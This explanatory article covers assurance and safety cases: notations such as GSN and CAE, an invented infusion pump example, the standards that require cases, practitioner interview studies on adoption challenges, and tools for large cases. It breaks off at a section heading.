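# Why practitioners find assurance cases hard to adopt: tools, process and skilled people

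## What an assurance case is and who has to produce one

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a defined use and environment. The property is often safety, and a safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers also write cases for security, reliability and availability. Companies that build cars, railway signals, nuclear plants, military equipment and medical devices produce them, partly to find out whether a system is good enough and partly because a customer or regulator wants to see the reasoning first. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes adoption as strong, though practitioners report difficulties with the work.

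The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, has a slightly stricter definition. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires a "reasoned and compelling" argument about one specified application in one specified environment. Test results don't meet that definition until someone has written down why they are enough.

### An argument in place of a checklist

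The main alternative to an assurance case is certification by prescribed steps. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, this approach developed as investigators studied accidents, authorities published practices that would have prevented them, and builders then had to show that they had followed those practices. It works well for building codes but less well for a new kind of system, which can fail in ways nobody has yet investigated. Advanced industries therefore moved towards standards that set objectives and leave more of the method open. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software.

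Even so, a developer who meets all 71 objectives never has to explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. The committee behind DO-178C presumably had reasons, but it did not publish them as an explicit argument. Rushby reconstructs part of the reasoning from the section on reviewing high-level software requirements. Two kinds of objective in that section are easy to explain. The software requirements must correctly cover everything in the system requirements, and they must add nothing else. Five other objectives fit neither kind, including one that engineers must be able to verify the requirements. Rushby reads some of the five as reasons to trust the comparison with the system requirements, since a reviewer can't compare vague requirements well.

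Even so, the checklist has a good record. Rushby reports that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements for systems built in software. But that record comes from familiar systems and methods, so it is weaker support for using checklists with unfamiliar ones. An explicit argument can address the ways a system differs from its predecessors. However, somebody has to write the argument and somebody else has to judge it, and a checklist spares both of them much of that work.

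### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, or about work done on it, that can be true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is the test data, analyses, records and expert opinion at the bottom of the case. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly, and it explains why that support is adequate. This reasoning is rarely a proof. Rushby calls the steps inductive, meaning that the evidence can strongly justify a claim without making it certain, so readers must still use their judgment.

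Authors can set out the same argument as a diagram or as text. The most used diagram is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began in the early 1990s. It has six main symbols:

- A goal is a rectangle containing one claim.
- A strategy is a parallelogram describing how a group of lower goals supports a higher one.
- A solution is a circle with a reference to an item of evidence.
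- A context is a box with rounded ends that gives the scope of a claim or defines a term.
- An assumption is an oval marked "A", for a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A justification is an oval marked "J", which explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.

Two kinds of arrow connect them. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in the context of". A solution may connect to a goal but not to a strategy, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly. One solution may support several goals, so a GSN diagram is not strictly a tree. A context or an assumption applies to everything below the point where it is attached, while a justification applies only to its own element. A correctly drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument, and SCSC states explicitly that using the notation does not establish that the argument is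 true.

The Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, needs only the three elements in its name, and Adelard lets authors omit the argument node where the intended readers already understand the approach. CAE uses different shapes from GSN and its arrows run the other way, but Rushby finds that the two differ mainly in that CAE authors tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN authors rely more on the diagram's structure to convey the argument.

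Plain narrative text is also acceptable in many settings. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says that it reaches the widest readership at low cost, but that not every engineer writes clearly, cross-references interrupt the flow, and a reader may need several passes to understand the argument. SCSC prefers diagrams unless the author can deal with these weaknesses, which is unsurprising since it also maintains the GSN standard. The guidance gives reasons for this preference but no measurements.

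### A small example: an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs, into a patient at a controlled rate. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists hazards that a maker should consider. The miniature case below is invented, but it uses three of those hazards: fluid flowing freely into the patient, a pumping mechanism that has drifted out of calibration, and a nurse entering the wrong dose.

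| Node | Type | Content | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The pump does not deliver a dangerous overdose | Supported by St1 |
| C1 | Context | Hospital wards, trained nurses, drugs in the pump's own drug library | Attached to G1 |
| St1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard that could cause an overdose | Supported by G2, G3 and G4 |
| A1 | Assumption | The hazard analysis has found every such hazard | Attached to St1 |
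| G2 | Goal | Fluid cannot run freely into the patient | Supported by Sn1 |
| G3 | Goal | The pump stops before a calibration fault causes a dangerous overdose | Supported by Sn2 and Sn3 |
| G4 | Goal | A wrongly entered dose does not lead to a dangerous infusion | Supported by Sn4 and Sn5 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Test report on the free-flow valve | Supports G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Test report on the flow sensor | Supports G3 |
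| Sn3 | Solution | Test results for the software that stops the motor | Supports G3 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Test results for the dose limits in the drug library | Supports G4 |
| Sn5 | Solution | Report of a usability study with nurses | Supports G4 |

G3, for example, needs both Sn2 and Sn3 as evidence. If the pumping mechanism drifts and starts to push fluid too fast, a flow sensor has to measure the actual rate, and software has to compare it with the rate the nurse programmed and stop the motor if the gap is too large. Sn2 is evidence that the sensor reads correctly, and Sn3 is evidence that the software reacts to the reading.

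A1 matters at least as much as any of the test reports, because if the hazard analysis missed a fourth route to an overdose, G2, G3 and G4 could all be true while G1 was false. FDA therefore recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which it says people often call a confidence case.

The example is easy to convert to CAE. The four goals become claims, St1 becomes an argument node, the solutions become evidence, and the arrows reverse direction. As a narrative, the example would be about a page of prose with references to five reports.

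A real case would be far larger than these twelve nodes. FDA names four broad hazards for the whole pump system: errors in delivery, the wrong therapy, contamination and physical injury. The example covers only part of the first. The guidance also has eight tables of more specific hazards and their possible causes, such as stuck keys, memory leaks, pets tampering with the pump and interference from mobile phones, and FDA tells manufacturers to look for others specific to their own design.

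### Who writes, reviews, assesses and approves a case

The organisation responsible for the system normally writes the case, with contributions from engineers in several disciplines. For the pump, software engineers would supply Sn3, human factors specialists would supply Sn5, and a safety engineer might assemble the whole case. SCSC notes that under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, the safety case for a jointly developed product can combine the customer's and suppliers' cases.

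Reviewers look for gaps and weak steps while the authors can still repair them. An assessor, who may work inside or outside the developing organisation, judges whether the finished case is acceptable. The approver, who then makes the decision that depends on the case, may be a manager releasing the product for production, a customer accepting delivery, or a regulator allowing the product onto the market. In a small company one person may do several of these jobs. Operators and maintenance staff also need the case because it records the conditions under which its claims hold. SCSC wants organisations to keep using it until they retire the system.

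### Terms for change and doubt

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and its test, or a component and the claim that depends on it. In the example, one link might run from the sensor's part number to Sn2, and another from Sn2 to G3. The FDA finds these links useful for showing that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that the maker has verified and validated every control.

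Change impact analysis means working out what else people must revise or recheck when part of a system changes. If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper flow sensor, Sn2 describes a part that is no longer in the pump, so G3 loses half its support and G1 is in doubt until someone runs new tests. A change of surroundings can have the same effect. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) requires engineers to determine whether they have a new product, a modified one, or an existing one in a modified environment.

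A defeater is a stated reason to doubt any claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning in the case. One defeater for the step from Sn2 to G3 would be "The laboratory tested the flow sensor only with water, and thicker drugs may give a false reading." The people writing the case can answer it with further argument or new evidence, perhaps a test with the thickest drug in the library.

Confidence assessment covers any method for judging how far to believe a case, such as peer review or a systematic search for defeaters. Diemert and colleagues explain that quantitative methods assign numbers to items such as Sn1 to Sn5 and use those numbers to calculate a degree of belief in G1.

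### Which standards and regulators ask for a case

The main safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in vehicles from motorcycles to trucks, but not mopeds. It requires a safety case. Under ISO's rules, a company that claims compliance can omit a requirement only if it has shown that the requirement does not apply, or if it has a rationale for the omission that has passed evaluation. The current edition is the second, published in 2018, and Part 1 of the next edition was still a working draft in March 2026.

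ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and Ruddle, in *Towards an ISO/SAE 21434 vehicle cybersecurity case*, identifies a cybersecurity assurance case as one of the standard's requirements. The first edition, published in August 2021 (ISO, 2021), is still current. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the working group, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, which would put publication in 2029 or later.

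Railway standards go further and fix the layout of a safety case. EN 50129, the 2018 signalling standard that accompanies the general standard EN 50126, divides it into six parts: a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, related safety cases, and a conclusion. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars and mining machines, instead lists topics that a safety case must address and leaves more of the argument to the developer. Both standards appear in the survey that SCSC published in August 2021.

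British practice uses the term "safety case" more broadly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies it to all the documentation a designer or site licensee uses to demonstrate nuclear safety. The Ministry of Defence applies it to the collected safety information for a project, with a shorter safety case report to summarise the arguments. Military aircraft have their own regulation, RA 1205. "The safety case" can therefore mean a diagram of a few pages or a large set of reports. The ministry encourages structured arguments, and *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of its ASEMS Online safety guidance, presents two ways to draw them.

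In some industries, the law requires an assurance case before a company can operate. A British gas transporter may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case, and nobody may build or run an offshore petroleum facility in Australian waters without a safety case in force for that stage of the facility's life, as SCSC records.

FDA recommends a safety assurance case for infusion pumps but does not require one. Its 2014 guidance, which is final and still in effect, lets manufacturers take another approach that satisfies the law. The agency turned to safety cases after a series of recalls and injuries, many of which it thought better design checks could have prevented. It recommends a case for every newly developed pump and for any modified pump that has never had one. FDA prescribes no notation, but it asks manufacturers who use their own format to add an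 executive summary to help its reviewers navigate the case.

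## What practitioners said when they were interviewed

By 2018, few researchers had asked engineers how they cope with writing safety cases. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people about what they gained from safety cases, what made the work hard and how they dealt with it.

### Nine participants from 45 invitations

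The researchers emailed 39 practitioners, whom they knew personally or found through software safety conferences and workshops, and six academics who had written safety cases in industrial projects. Nine people agreed to take part:

- two software developers, one of them a chief technology officer
- two safety analysts
- one research engineer
- two assessors from a US federal certifying agency
- two researchers from a US university

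Their experience ranged from six to 25 years and averaged 15. Between them they covered cars, railways, medical devices and aviation.

Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers read the transcripts and drew up a codebook, which is a list of labels for the themes that came up. Another researcher, who had no part in drawing up the list, then applied the labels to the same interviews. The team compared the results with Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

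κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgments on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. In an invented example, both sides decide whether the label "managing change" applies to each of nine interviews. If one side applies it to five interviews and the other applies it to four of those five, they agree on eight of the nine. Chance would give about 49% agreement, so kappa is 0.78. If each side applies the label to five interviews but they disagree on two of the nine, kappa drops to 0.55.

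Cheng and colleagues discarded every label that scored below 0.6. The remaining labels averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is good agreement, though including the discarded labels would have lowered the average. The team doesn't report how many labels they discarded or what those labels were about, so this step could have removed a difficulty that participants described in vague or varied terms.

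After the interviews, the researchers surveyed the participants, asking them to rate the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important") and to comment on how to overcome the challenges. The team also worked these comments into the codebook, but the paper does not report a second agreement check.

### Four benefits

| Benefit | Participants who raised it | Average rating |
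|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Thinking about safety more rigorously | 3 | 3.86 |
| Covering new systems that no regulation addresses yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Being easy to understand and engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

One of the federal assessors said that a structured case lets a manufacturer explain a design to somebody who has never seen it, and lets the assessor point to exactly where the problem is. Having to write the reasoning down also helps authors think rigorously. A safety analyst described an author noticing a gap: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Both software developers also valued safety cases for this reason.

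The number of people who raised a benefit was a poor guide to how highly the group rated it. Only two participants, the two with the most experience of safety cases, brought up new systems, but the whole group then rated that benefit well above ease of understanding, which four had mentioned.

Some of the nine may not have returned the survey. An average of whole-number ratings is a whole number divided by the number of people who answered. The published averages of 3.86, 3.71 and 3.14 match 27/7, 26/7 and 22/7, and among groups of nine or fewer, only a group of seven could produce them. This suggests that seven people answered, although the inference fails if some of them skipped questions. If seven did answer, the difference between 3.86 and 3.71 is equivalent to one person changing one rating by one point.

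### Seven challenges

In the order of their average ratings, the challenges were:

1. Scalability. Readers get lost in large cases, especially in diagrams. Cheng and colleagues name two commercial tools, ASCE and TurboAC, but find that current tools either lack good features for handling large cases or serve a narrow field and have few users.
2. Managing change. A change to a software requirement may mean a change to the case, and participants had no effective mechanism for carrying it through.
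3. Special skills. The notation is easy to read, but writing a convincing argument takes considerable experience. Because the work is often sensitive, beginners find few real examples to learn from.
4. System complexity. Most safety-critical systems are intricate, many are connected to other systems, and experts from several disciplines have to argue about them together.
5. Uncertainty, trust and confidence. Participants found it hard to capture these "intangible" matters in a case, and hard to establish trust in the finished argument.
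6. Too much flexibility. The manufacturer writes the argument and may overlook or omit something, whether from confirmation bias or from self-interest. The maker of the infusion pump described earlier could leave out a fourth route to an overdose, for instance.
7. Incomplete information. Flawed safety requirements, thin test coverage and missing trace links leave authors without facts that the argument needs.

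All seven averaged above 3, so participants considered even the lowest at least moderately important. The paper shows the averages only as bars in a chart. With seven respondents, one person changing a rating by one point would shift an average by 0.14, so the differences between neighbours on this list may not mean much.

Cheng and colleagues trace most of these difficulties to shortcomings in tools, process and people. Weak tools make large cases hard to handle and changes hard to follow. Companies separate work on the case from the rest of development, so engineers deal with changes ad hoc and struggle to gather accurate information. Too few people have the experience to reliably capture the safety issues of a complex system.

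The grouping is useful but incomplete. Managing change belongs under both tools and process, which may partly explain why it ranks so high. Confidence and excessive flexibility don't clearly fit under any of the headings. Both are about whether anyone should believe the case, and a better editor or a smoother process would not remove a manufacturer's interest in a favourable conclusion.

### Six recommendations

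Seven of the nine participants recommended starting the assurance case early and updating it often, and seven recommended a stronger safety analysis involving more kinds of people. Six wanted direct, well-structured arguments, and six thought tools were worth seeking out despite their faults. Five combined diagrams with text and tables. Four wanted the profession to share more examples, patterns and guidelines.

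These are counts of who raised a subject. The survey asked people to rate benefits and challenges but not recommendations, so the five who never mentioned knowledge sharing may well favour it. The researchers also didn't test any of the advice by comparing projects that followed it with projects that didn't. Cheng and colleagues remark, without giving figures, that companies rarely practise early integration or use diverse teams, although the safety literature has long recommended both.

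### How far nine interviews can go

A small set of interviews is much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. If 30% of all practitioners have a certain problem, and everyone who has it mentions it when asked, then nine practitioners picked at random have a 96% chance of including at least one who mentions it (1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96). For a problem that affects 10% of practitioners, the chance is 61%. The list of seven challenges therefore probably contains the most common ones, but there may well be others that none of the interviewees had encountered.

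A sample of nine is too small to show whether practitioners in general are keener on starting early than on sharing knowledge. Seven out of nine is 78%, but even with a random sample, the true share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97% (the exact 95% confidence interval). For four out of nine, the range is 14% to 79%, which overlaps heavily with the first.

The sample also wasn't random. People who attend safety conferences and give researchers an hour of their time probably think better of safety cases than the average engineer does, which would raise the benefit ratings. Engineers who had tried the method and dropped it, or whose companies had never started, had less reason to reply. They are the ones who could explain why people don't adopt safety cases, so the study is more informative about what makes the work hard for those who already do it.

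Participants' roles also affect what they could have seen. Only four of the nine were developers or safety analysts. The two assessors mainly read cases that others have written, and the two academics, though experienced authors, worked on industrial cases as outside collaborators. Probably only a minority of the group had kept a case up to date through years of product changes.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nine participants is a small number, but they argue that whatever the participants had in common is likely to be representative because they came from many industries and roles. A difficulty described by both a developer in one industry and an assessor in another is indeed unlikely to be a quirk of one workplace. But the paper gives head counts for the benefits and the recommendations and not for any of the seven challenges. For those it uses phrases such as "many participants"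 and "some of our participants", so readers can't tell how widely the group shared each complaint.

### A check from two Swedish vehicle makers

In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020) studied what a car maker and a truck maker in Sweden would need from assurance cases for cybersecurity. Their study is the closest thing to an independent check on Cheng's list of challenges, though it concerns a different country and a different property. Their paper does not cite Cheng's, so they are unlikely to have borrowed the list.

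They count 28 participants, two of whom were researchers at the partner university. Panels of security leaders at both companies began by agreeing on what they expected from a security case. The rest of the study took place only at the truck maker, for lack of resources. Twelve employees met for a workshop, split into groups of four and spent 45 minutes thinking up situations in which somebody at the company would use a security case. They produced thirteen, for roles as different as salesman, software developer and project manager. Ten people, including the two university researchers, then ranked the thirteen by their value to the company. The top five were:

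- proving to authorities that the company complies with a standard or law
- deciding whether a project is ready for production
- assessing the security of a product and planning improvements
- holding suppliers to their security requirements
- defending the company in court

The researchers interviewed five employees whose jobs matched these uses. They interviewed a solution train engineer (who coordinates several development teams) and a solution manager together, then a functional safety assessor, a component owner and a senior lawyer separately. Each interview covered the value of a security case, its content, how it would fit into existing work, and the challenges.

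Mohamad and colleagues report that most participants saw traceability and change analysis as main challenges. Other major challenges were finding people with the right skills, defining roles, and acquiring tools that work with those the company already uses. Almost all of these have counterparts in Cheng's list, where change ranked second and special skills third. Missing trace links were part of the problem of incomplete information, and Cheng's participants complained about tools throughout.

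However, the paper does not make clear who the majority were, and it gives no count. Only the interviews had a part set aside for challenges. In the published accounts of those interviews, four of the five interviewees named the difficulty of finding competent people. None of the accounts lists traceability as a challenge, although the safety assessor wanted an impact analysis for every project that changes the system, and the component owner wanted a tool to keep track of versions. The published details alone support ranking skills first at least as strongly as they support ranking traceability first.

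Many of the participants had not yet done the work they were describing, so much of the study covers the difficulties they expected. The workshop opened with a presentation for people who had never come across a security case, and ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that now requires one, was still a draft. The component owner spoke instead from experience with safety cases, where even trained people had found the actual work much more complicated than their training.

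The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. Both companies are in one country, the researchers chose participants for their expertise and availability, and the pressure of upcoming standards may have influenced the ranking of uses. Three of the five authors worked for Volvo Cars or AB Volvo, and a security expert from the company, also an author, sat in on every interview. That could have made interviewees more polite about the idea than they would have been in private.

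A North American team that asked experienced people about safety and a Swedish team that asked mostly newcomers about security both reported problems with change, skills and tools. Even with these reservations, that agreement makes it seem safe to treat all three as real obstacles. The studies differ on size. The difficulty of reading a large case ranked first in Cheng's survey, while at the truck maker two interviewees worried about the complexity of the vehicle itself and nobody complained about an unreadable case. This may only mean that the company did not yet have a large one. Any ranking of the obstacles therefore seems provisional.

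### Why the samples stay small

Larger studies would help, but researchers have trouble finding people to interview. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) approached companies in Europe and the US to ask how they handle evidence about security. Companies often replied that the topic was on the agenda but that nobody was working on it yet, and six eventually took part. The researchers admit that this makes it difficult to argue for saturation, the point at which further interviews stop turning up new themes. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss saturation.

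In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) observe that strict nondisclosure policies keep many companies from sharing real cases, and that researchers seldom measure the benefits in practice or publish the results. Outsiders can often get no closer to a real case than an interview, and they usually can't compare the engineer's account with the case itself.

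Surveys can reach more people than interviews, but they give less detail. In *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) surveyed 124 safety practitioners online, though their questions were about safety work in general.

The most recent interviews add little about the obstacles to adopting assurance cases. Mohamad's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), revisits the workshop, ranking and interviews of the 2020 study. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people in the EU on a related subject, regulation and the quality of data for machine learning. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert writes that knowledge of how practitioners adopt methods for assessing confidence is still limited.

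| Study | Year | Method | People | Sector and subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and Nyokabi | 2018 | Online survey | 124 | Several industries, mainly in Europe; safety practice |
| Mohamad and colleagues | 2024 | Individual and group interviews | 12 | Automotive and medical; security evidence |
| Diemert and colleagues | 2024 | Interviews | 19 | Several industries; confidence in assurance cases |
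| *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* | 2026 | Interviews | 14 | Machine learning in the EU; data quality and regulation |

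## Large cases and the tools for handling them

The infusion pump example has twelve nodes, while real cases can have hundreds or thousands. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai describe part of an unmanned aircraft case with more than 500 elements, and their colleagues at NASA produced an argument with well over 2,000 elements for a twin-engine aircraft model. Sivakumar's *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 documents. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated size highest among the challenges.

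### How a case outgrows its readers

A case grows by multiplication, because each new level of detail splits every claim on the level above. Suppose that every goal above the bottom level has one strategy and b lower goals, that there are d levels of branching, and that every goal at the bottom has one item of evidence. The number of nodes is then:

N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) + (b^d − 1)/(b − 1) + b^d

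The three terms count the goals, the strategies and the solutions. With b = 4, the totals are:

| Levels of branching | Goals | Strategies | Solutions | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 42 |
| 3 | 85 | 21 | 64 | 170 |
| 4 | 341 | 85 | 256 | 682 |
| 5 | 1,365 | 341 | 1,024 | 2,730 |

A case can easily reach four levels, for example the hazards, the causes of each hazard, the subsystems that contribute to each cause, and the requirements on each subsystem. With five branches at every split instead of four, the same depth takes 1,562 nodes. Real cases are less regular, but they also have contexts, assumptions and justifications, which the formula doesn't count.

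Nobody can take in a diagram of 682 nodes at once. If each of the 256 goals on the bottom level is drawn as a box 3 centimetres wide, that row is 7.7 metres long. On a screen, the text is illegible when the whole diagram is visible, so a reader has to zoom in and lose sight of most of the argument.

Reading one branch at a time often doesn't solve this, because the branches can depend on each other. In the pump case, G3 (the pump stops after a calibration fault) and G4 (a wrongly entered dose does no harm) look separate, but they would interact if the software that stops the motor shared a processor with the software that checks doses. If the dose check used too much processor time, the motor could stop late, and someone who had read only the branch under G3 would not see the problem. In its guidance, SCSC warns about this kind of interference and asks for a separate argument about how the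 system shares out its resources.

Large cases also tend to have several authors. SCSC notes that when teams write their parts separately, they may never record how the parts relate. A reviewer then can't easily tell whether the parts cover the whole system, repeat each other or rest on incompatible assumptions.

### Modules, layers and queries

SCSC recommends dividing a large case into modules. According to fortiss' *ExplicitCase Assurance Case Editor*, the help page for a research tool, a GSN module holds the goals, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of the case. A module can contain an "away goal", which refers to a goal in another module. The author can't develop an away goal where it appears, because its support belongs in the other module.

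In the pump case, the assumption that the hazard analysis is complete (A1) could become an away goal. The main diagram would still have one box for it, and a separate module would contain the argument about how engineers searched for hazards. A reader who cares about overdoses could then follow the main argument without reading that module.

Each module needs an interface that records what it offers, what it needs from other modules and what it assumes. SCSC points out that people easily overlook simple mismatches, such as different units of measure. If a supplier's module gives the flow sensor's error in millilitres per minute and the pump maker reads the figure as millilitres per hour, the real error is sixty times larger than the pump maker thinks, even though both modules could be correct on their own.

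Denney and Pai divided a real aviation case, for a radar-based system that keeps unmanned aircraft away from other traffic, into modules. Separate modules cover detection, avoidance, new hazards the system might create, the airspace to watch, and the phases of flight. The module on flight phases contains six arguments, one of which covers taxiing and take-off.

Some properties are hard to handle this way. Suppose the pump must stop within 200 milliseconds of a fault, and the signal passes through four components, each of which takes up to 60 milliseconds. The worst-case total is 240 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit even if the four longest delays never occur together in practice. Testing the whole pump would give a fairer answer, but the result would not belong to any one component's module. SCSC advises designers to consider such properties as early as possible.

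Modules also take effort to create and maintain. Interfaces for highly critical systems need a lot of detail, and SCSC sees little value in defining them between less critical parts that nobody expects to change. Poor document control can cancel the benefit of modules. If four module reports each cite the current issue number of the other three, reissuing one means reissuing all four. SCSC's solution is to list the current issues in a single index, so that the reports don't have to cite each other.

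Layers, by contrast, collapse part of an argument in place. In AdvoCATE, the assurance case tool that Denney and Pai built at NASA, an author can replace a branch, or a chain of strategies, with one summary node that readers can open or close. If the author of the 682-node case collapsed everything below the second level, a reader would see 26 nodes. Someone would still have to review the other 656, so layers make a case easier to navigate but not much quicker to check.

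Queries let readers pull out only the parts of a case they need. Denney and Pai used AdvoCATE to search part of an unmanned aircraft's case for every goal tagged with a regulation, together with everything below it. The tool returned two fragments, which showed that those claims still lacked evidence. But if an author forgets to tag a goal, the query will miss it, and the reader won't know.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some parts of a case than on others. NASA's *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* describes how the agency's independent verification team wanted to add a risk assessment to its case for the Moon mission, to determine which branches should get attention.

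### Direct arguments, with text around the diagrams

These remedies organise what is already written, but it also helps to write less. Some participants recommended direct arguments to Cheng and colleagues. One, an assessor, wanted logically divided claims, a defensible argument and evidence tailored to it. Another, a software developer, tried to divide safety concerns "orthogonally", so that they don't overlap. In the pump case, treating "free flow" and "valve failure" as separate hazards would mean arguing the same point twice, because a failed valve is one cause of free flow.

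SCSC blames much of the bulk on authors who include anything that might have some bearing on safety. It recommends three linked arguments instead of one:

- A risk argument contains only claims about the system and the causes of its hazards, such as "Fluid cannot run freely into the patient".
- A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as the accuracy of the equipment that tested the valve.
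- A conformance argument explains how the work meets a standard or regulation.

The author marks the points in the risk argument that a confidence argument supports. SCSC asks for a confidence argument only where a step is critical, unusual or hard to believe.

Practitioners combine diagrams with text. A safety analyst told Cheng and colleagues that he uses GSN in small amounts, surrounded by text and tables that explain what each diagram is for, which helps him remember when he returns to a case later. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN, 13 had used narrative text and 11 had used both. Four complained about the notations, and one of them said that details such as context and packages distract from the premises and the reasoning.

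All this advice comes from experience rather than tests. Small diagrams within text seem the safest suggestion, because they take little effort and need no special software.

### What a tool can do

An author can draw a small GSN diagram in any drawing program, but a dedicated tool becomes useful when the case is too large to check by eye. AdvoCATE (Assurance Case Automation Toolset) is a good example because it covers many functions. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) presents it as a response to the growing use of assurance cases.

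AdvoCATE users draw a diagram by placing nodes and links on a canvas, and can continue on a second canvas when the first fills up. A miniature view of the whole diagram highlights the part on screen.

The tool checks the syntax every time the user saves. Circular reasoning, duplicate labels and more than one top goal count as errors. A node with two parents produces only a warning, because authors often want one piece of evidence to support two claims. Users can change these settings. Such checks catch mistakes in the diagram's structure, but they don't test whether the reasoning is sound.

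Nodes can also store links to evidence, such as hazard logs, test results and design documents. According to Denney and Pai, Adelard's commercial tool ASCE has a plugin that copies content from outside documents into the case and later checks it against the originals. But De la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle, in *Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, find that evidence management probably has the least dedicated tool support of any assurance activity, and that companies usually handle it with general document systems or even spreadsheets.

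The most ambitious function is generating parts of the argument. AdvoCATE does this with patterns, which are arguments with blanks in them, such as "Hazard ___ is mitigated", "Cause ___ is managed" and "Safety requirement ___ holds". It takes a table from the hazard analysis, fills in the blanks row by row and attaches each new piece at the right place. For example, one entry in the table for an unmanned aircraft concerns parts that come loose. It has two remedies, better fasteners and pre-flight checks, each with its own requirement. The tool turns this entry into a small branch with two strategies and two goals at the bottom. It can also convert the output of AutoCert, a program that verifies source code, into a branch that sets out the steps of the proof.

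This method produced the aircraft argument with more than 2,000 nodes, which covers over 500 requirements, and nobody had to draw the nodes by hand. Denney and Pai argue that a pattern is also easier to review than the argument it produces, because it is much smaller. That seems right for the reasoning, which is the same in every branch. But somebody still has to check that each row of the table is true and that the pattern suits it. It is also easy to produce a case that nobody reads when a tool can add 2,000 nodes at once.

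AdvoCATE can support review by testing properties of the whole argument. Denney and Pai used it to check whether every goal in part of the aircraft case eventually led to evidence, and it listed the goals that did not. It can also calculate measures such as the share of goals that still need work. DiaSAR, another research tool, records the discussion, including whether reviewers have accepted, questioned or challenged each part of the argument.

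Tools also produce reports, which matters when a regulator wants a document in a fixed format. AdvoCATE has a prototype report generator that combines standard text with query results, so the claims in the report come straight from the current case. NASA has since added other features, including risk levels before and after safety measures, and bow tie diagrams, which show a dangerous event between its causes and its consequences.

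Denney and Pai hypothesize that the functions save time and effort. Their evidence is a set of worked examples from real aviation projects, which show that the functions work but not how much time they save.

### The tools on sale

AdvoCATE is far from typical. Denney and Pai reviewed the commercial tools available when they wrote and found none with the same automation. They described five products:

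| Tool | How authors build the case | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | Diagrams in GSN, CAE and other notations | Tables, custom reports, content from outside documents |
| Astah GSN | GSN diagrams | One-click export of a branch into a module |
| NOR-STA | A hierarchy of claims in a web browser | Export to GSN, scoring of arguments, reports |
| Safety Case Toolkit | GSN diagrams and text | Export of the whole case as a website |
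| TurboAC | Goals, strategies and solutions, also as a table | Fault trees and risk tables, mainly for medical devices |

Tool support for modular arguments has improved since 2021, when SCSC wrote that very few tools fully supported them. Adelard now says that its tool ASCE fully supports version 3 of the GSN standard, and that the plugin it sells for modular cases updates the overview and manages references between modules.

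*Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools*, a 2018 survey by Maksimov, Fung and colleagues, lists 37 tools and compares how well they help users create, maintain, assess and report on a case. In a follow-up, Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik (2020) examined the assessment features of ten tools, along with their strengths and weaknesses.

Thirty-seven tools is a lot for a small profession, so the shortage is of good tools. Drawing on these surveys, de la Vara and colleagues write that most of the tools are open source and need to mature, and that few can handle patterns or generate arguments. They call ASCE arguably the main commercial tool but consider its automation limited. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2021) reviewed 51 papers for *Security Assurance Cases* and concluded that the methods proposed for security cases still lacked both tool support and validation.

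### Why companies build their own or hesitate to buy

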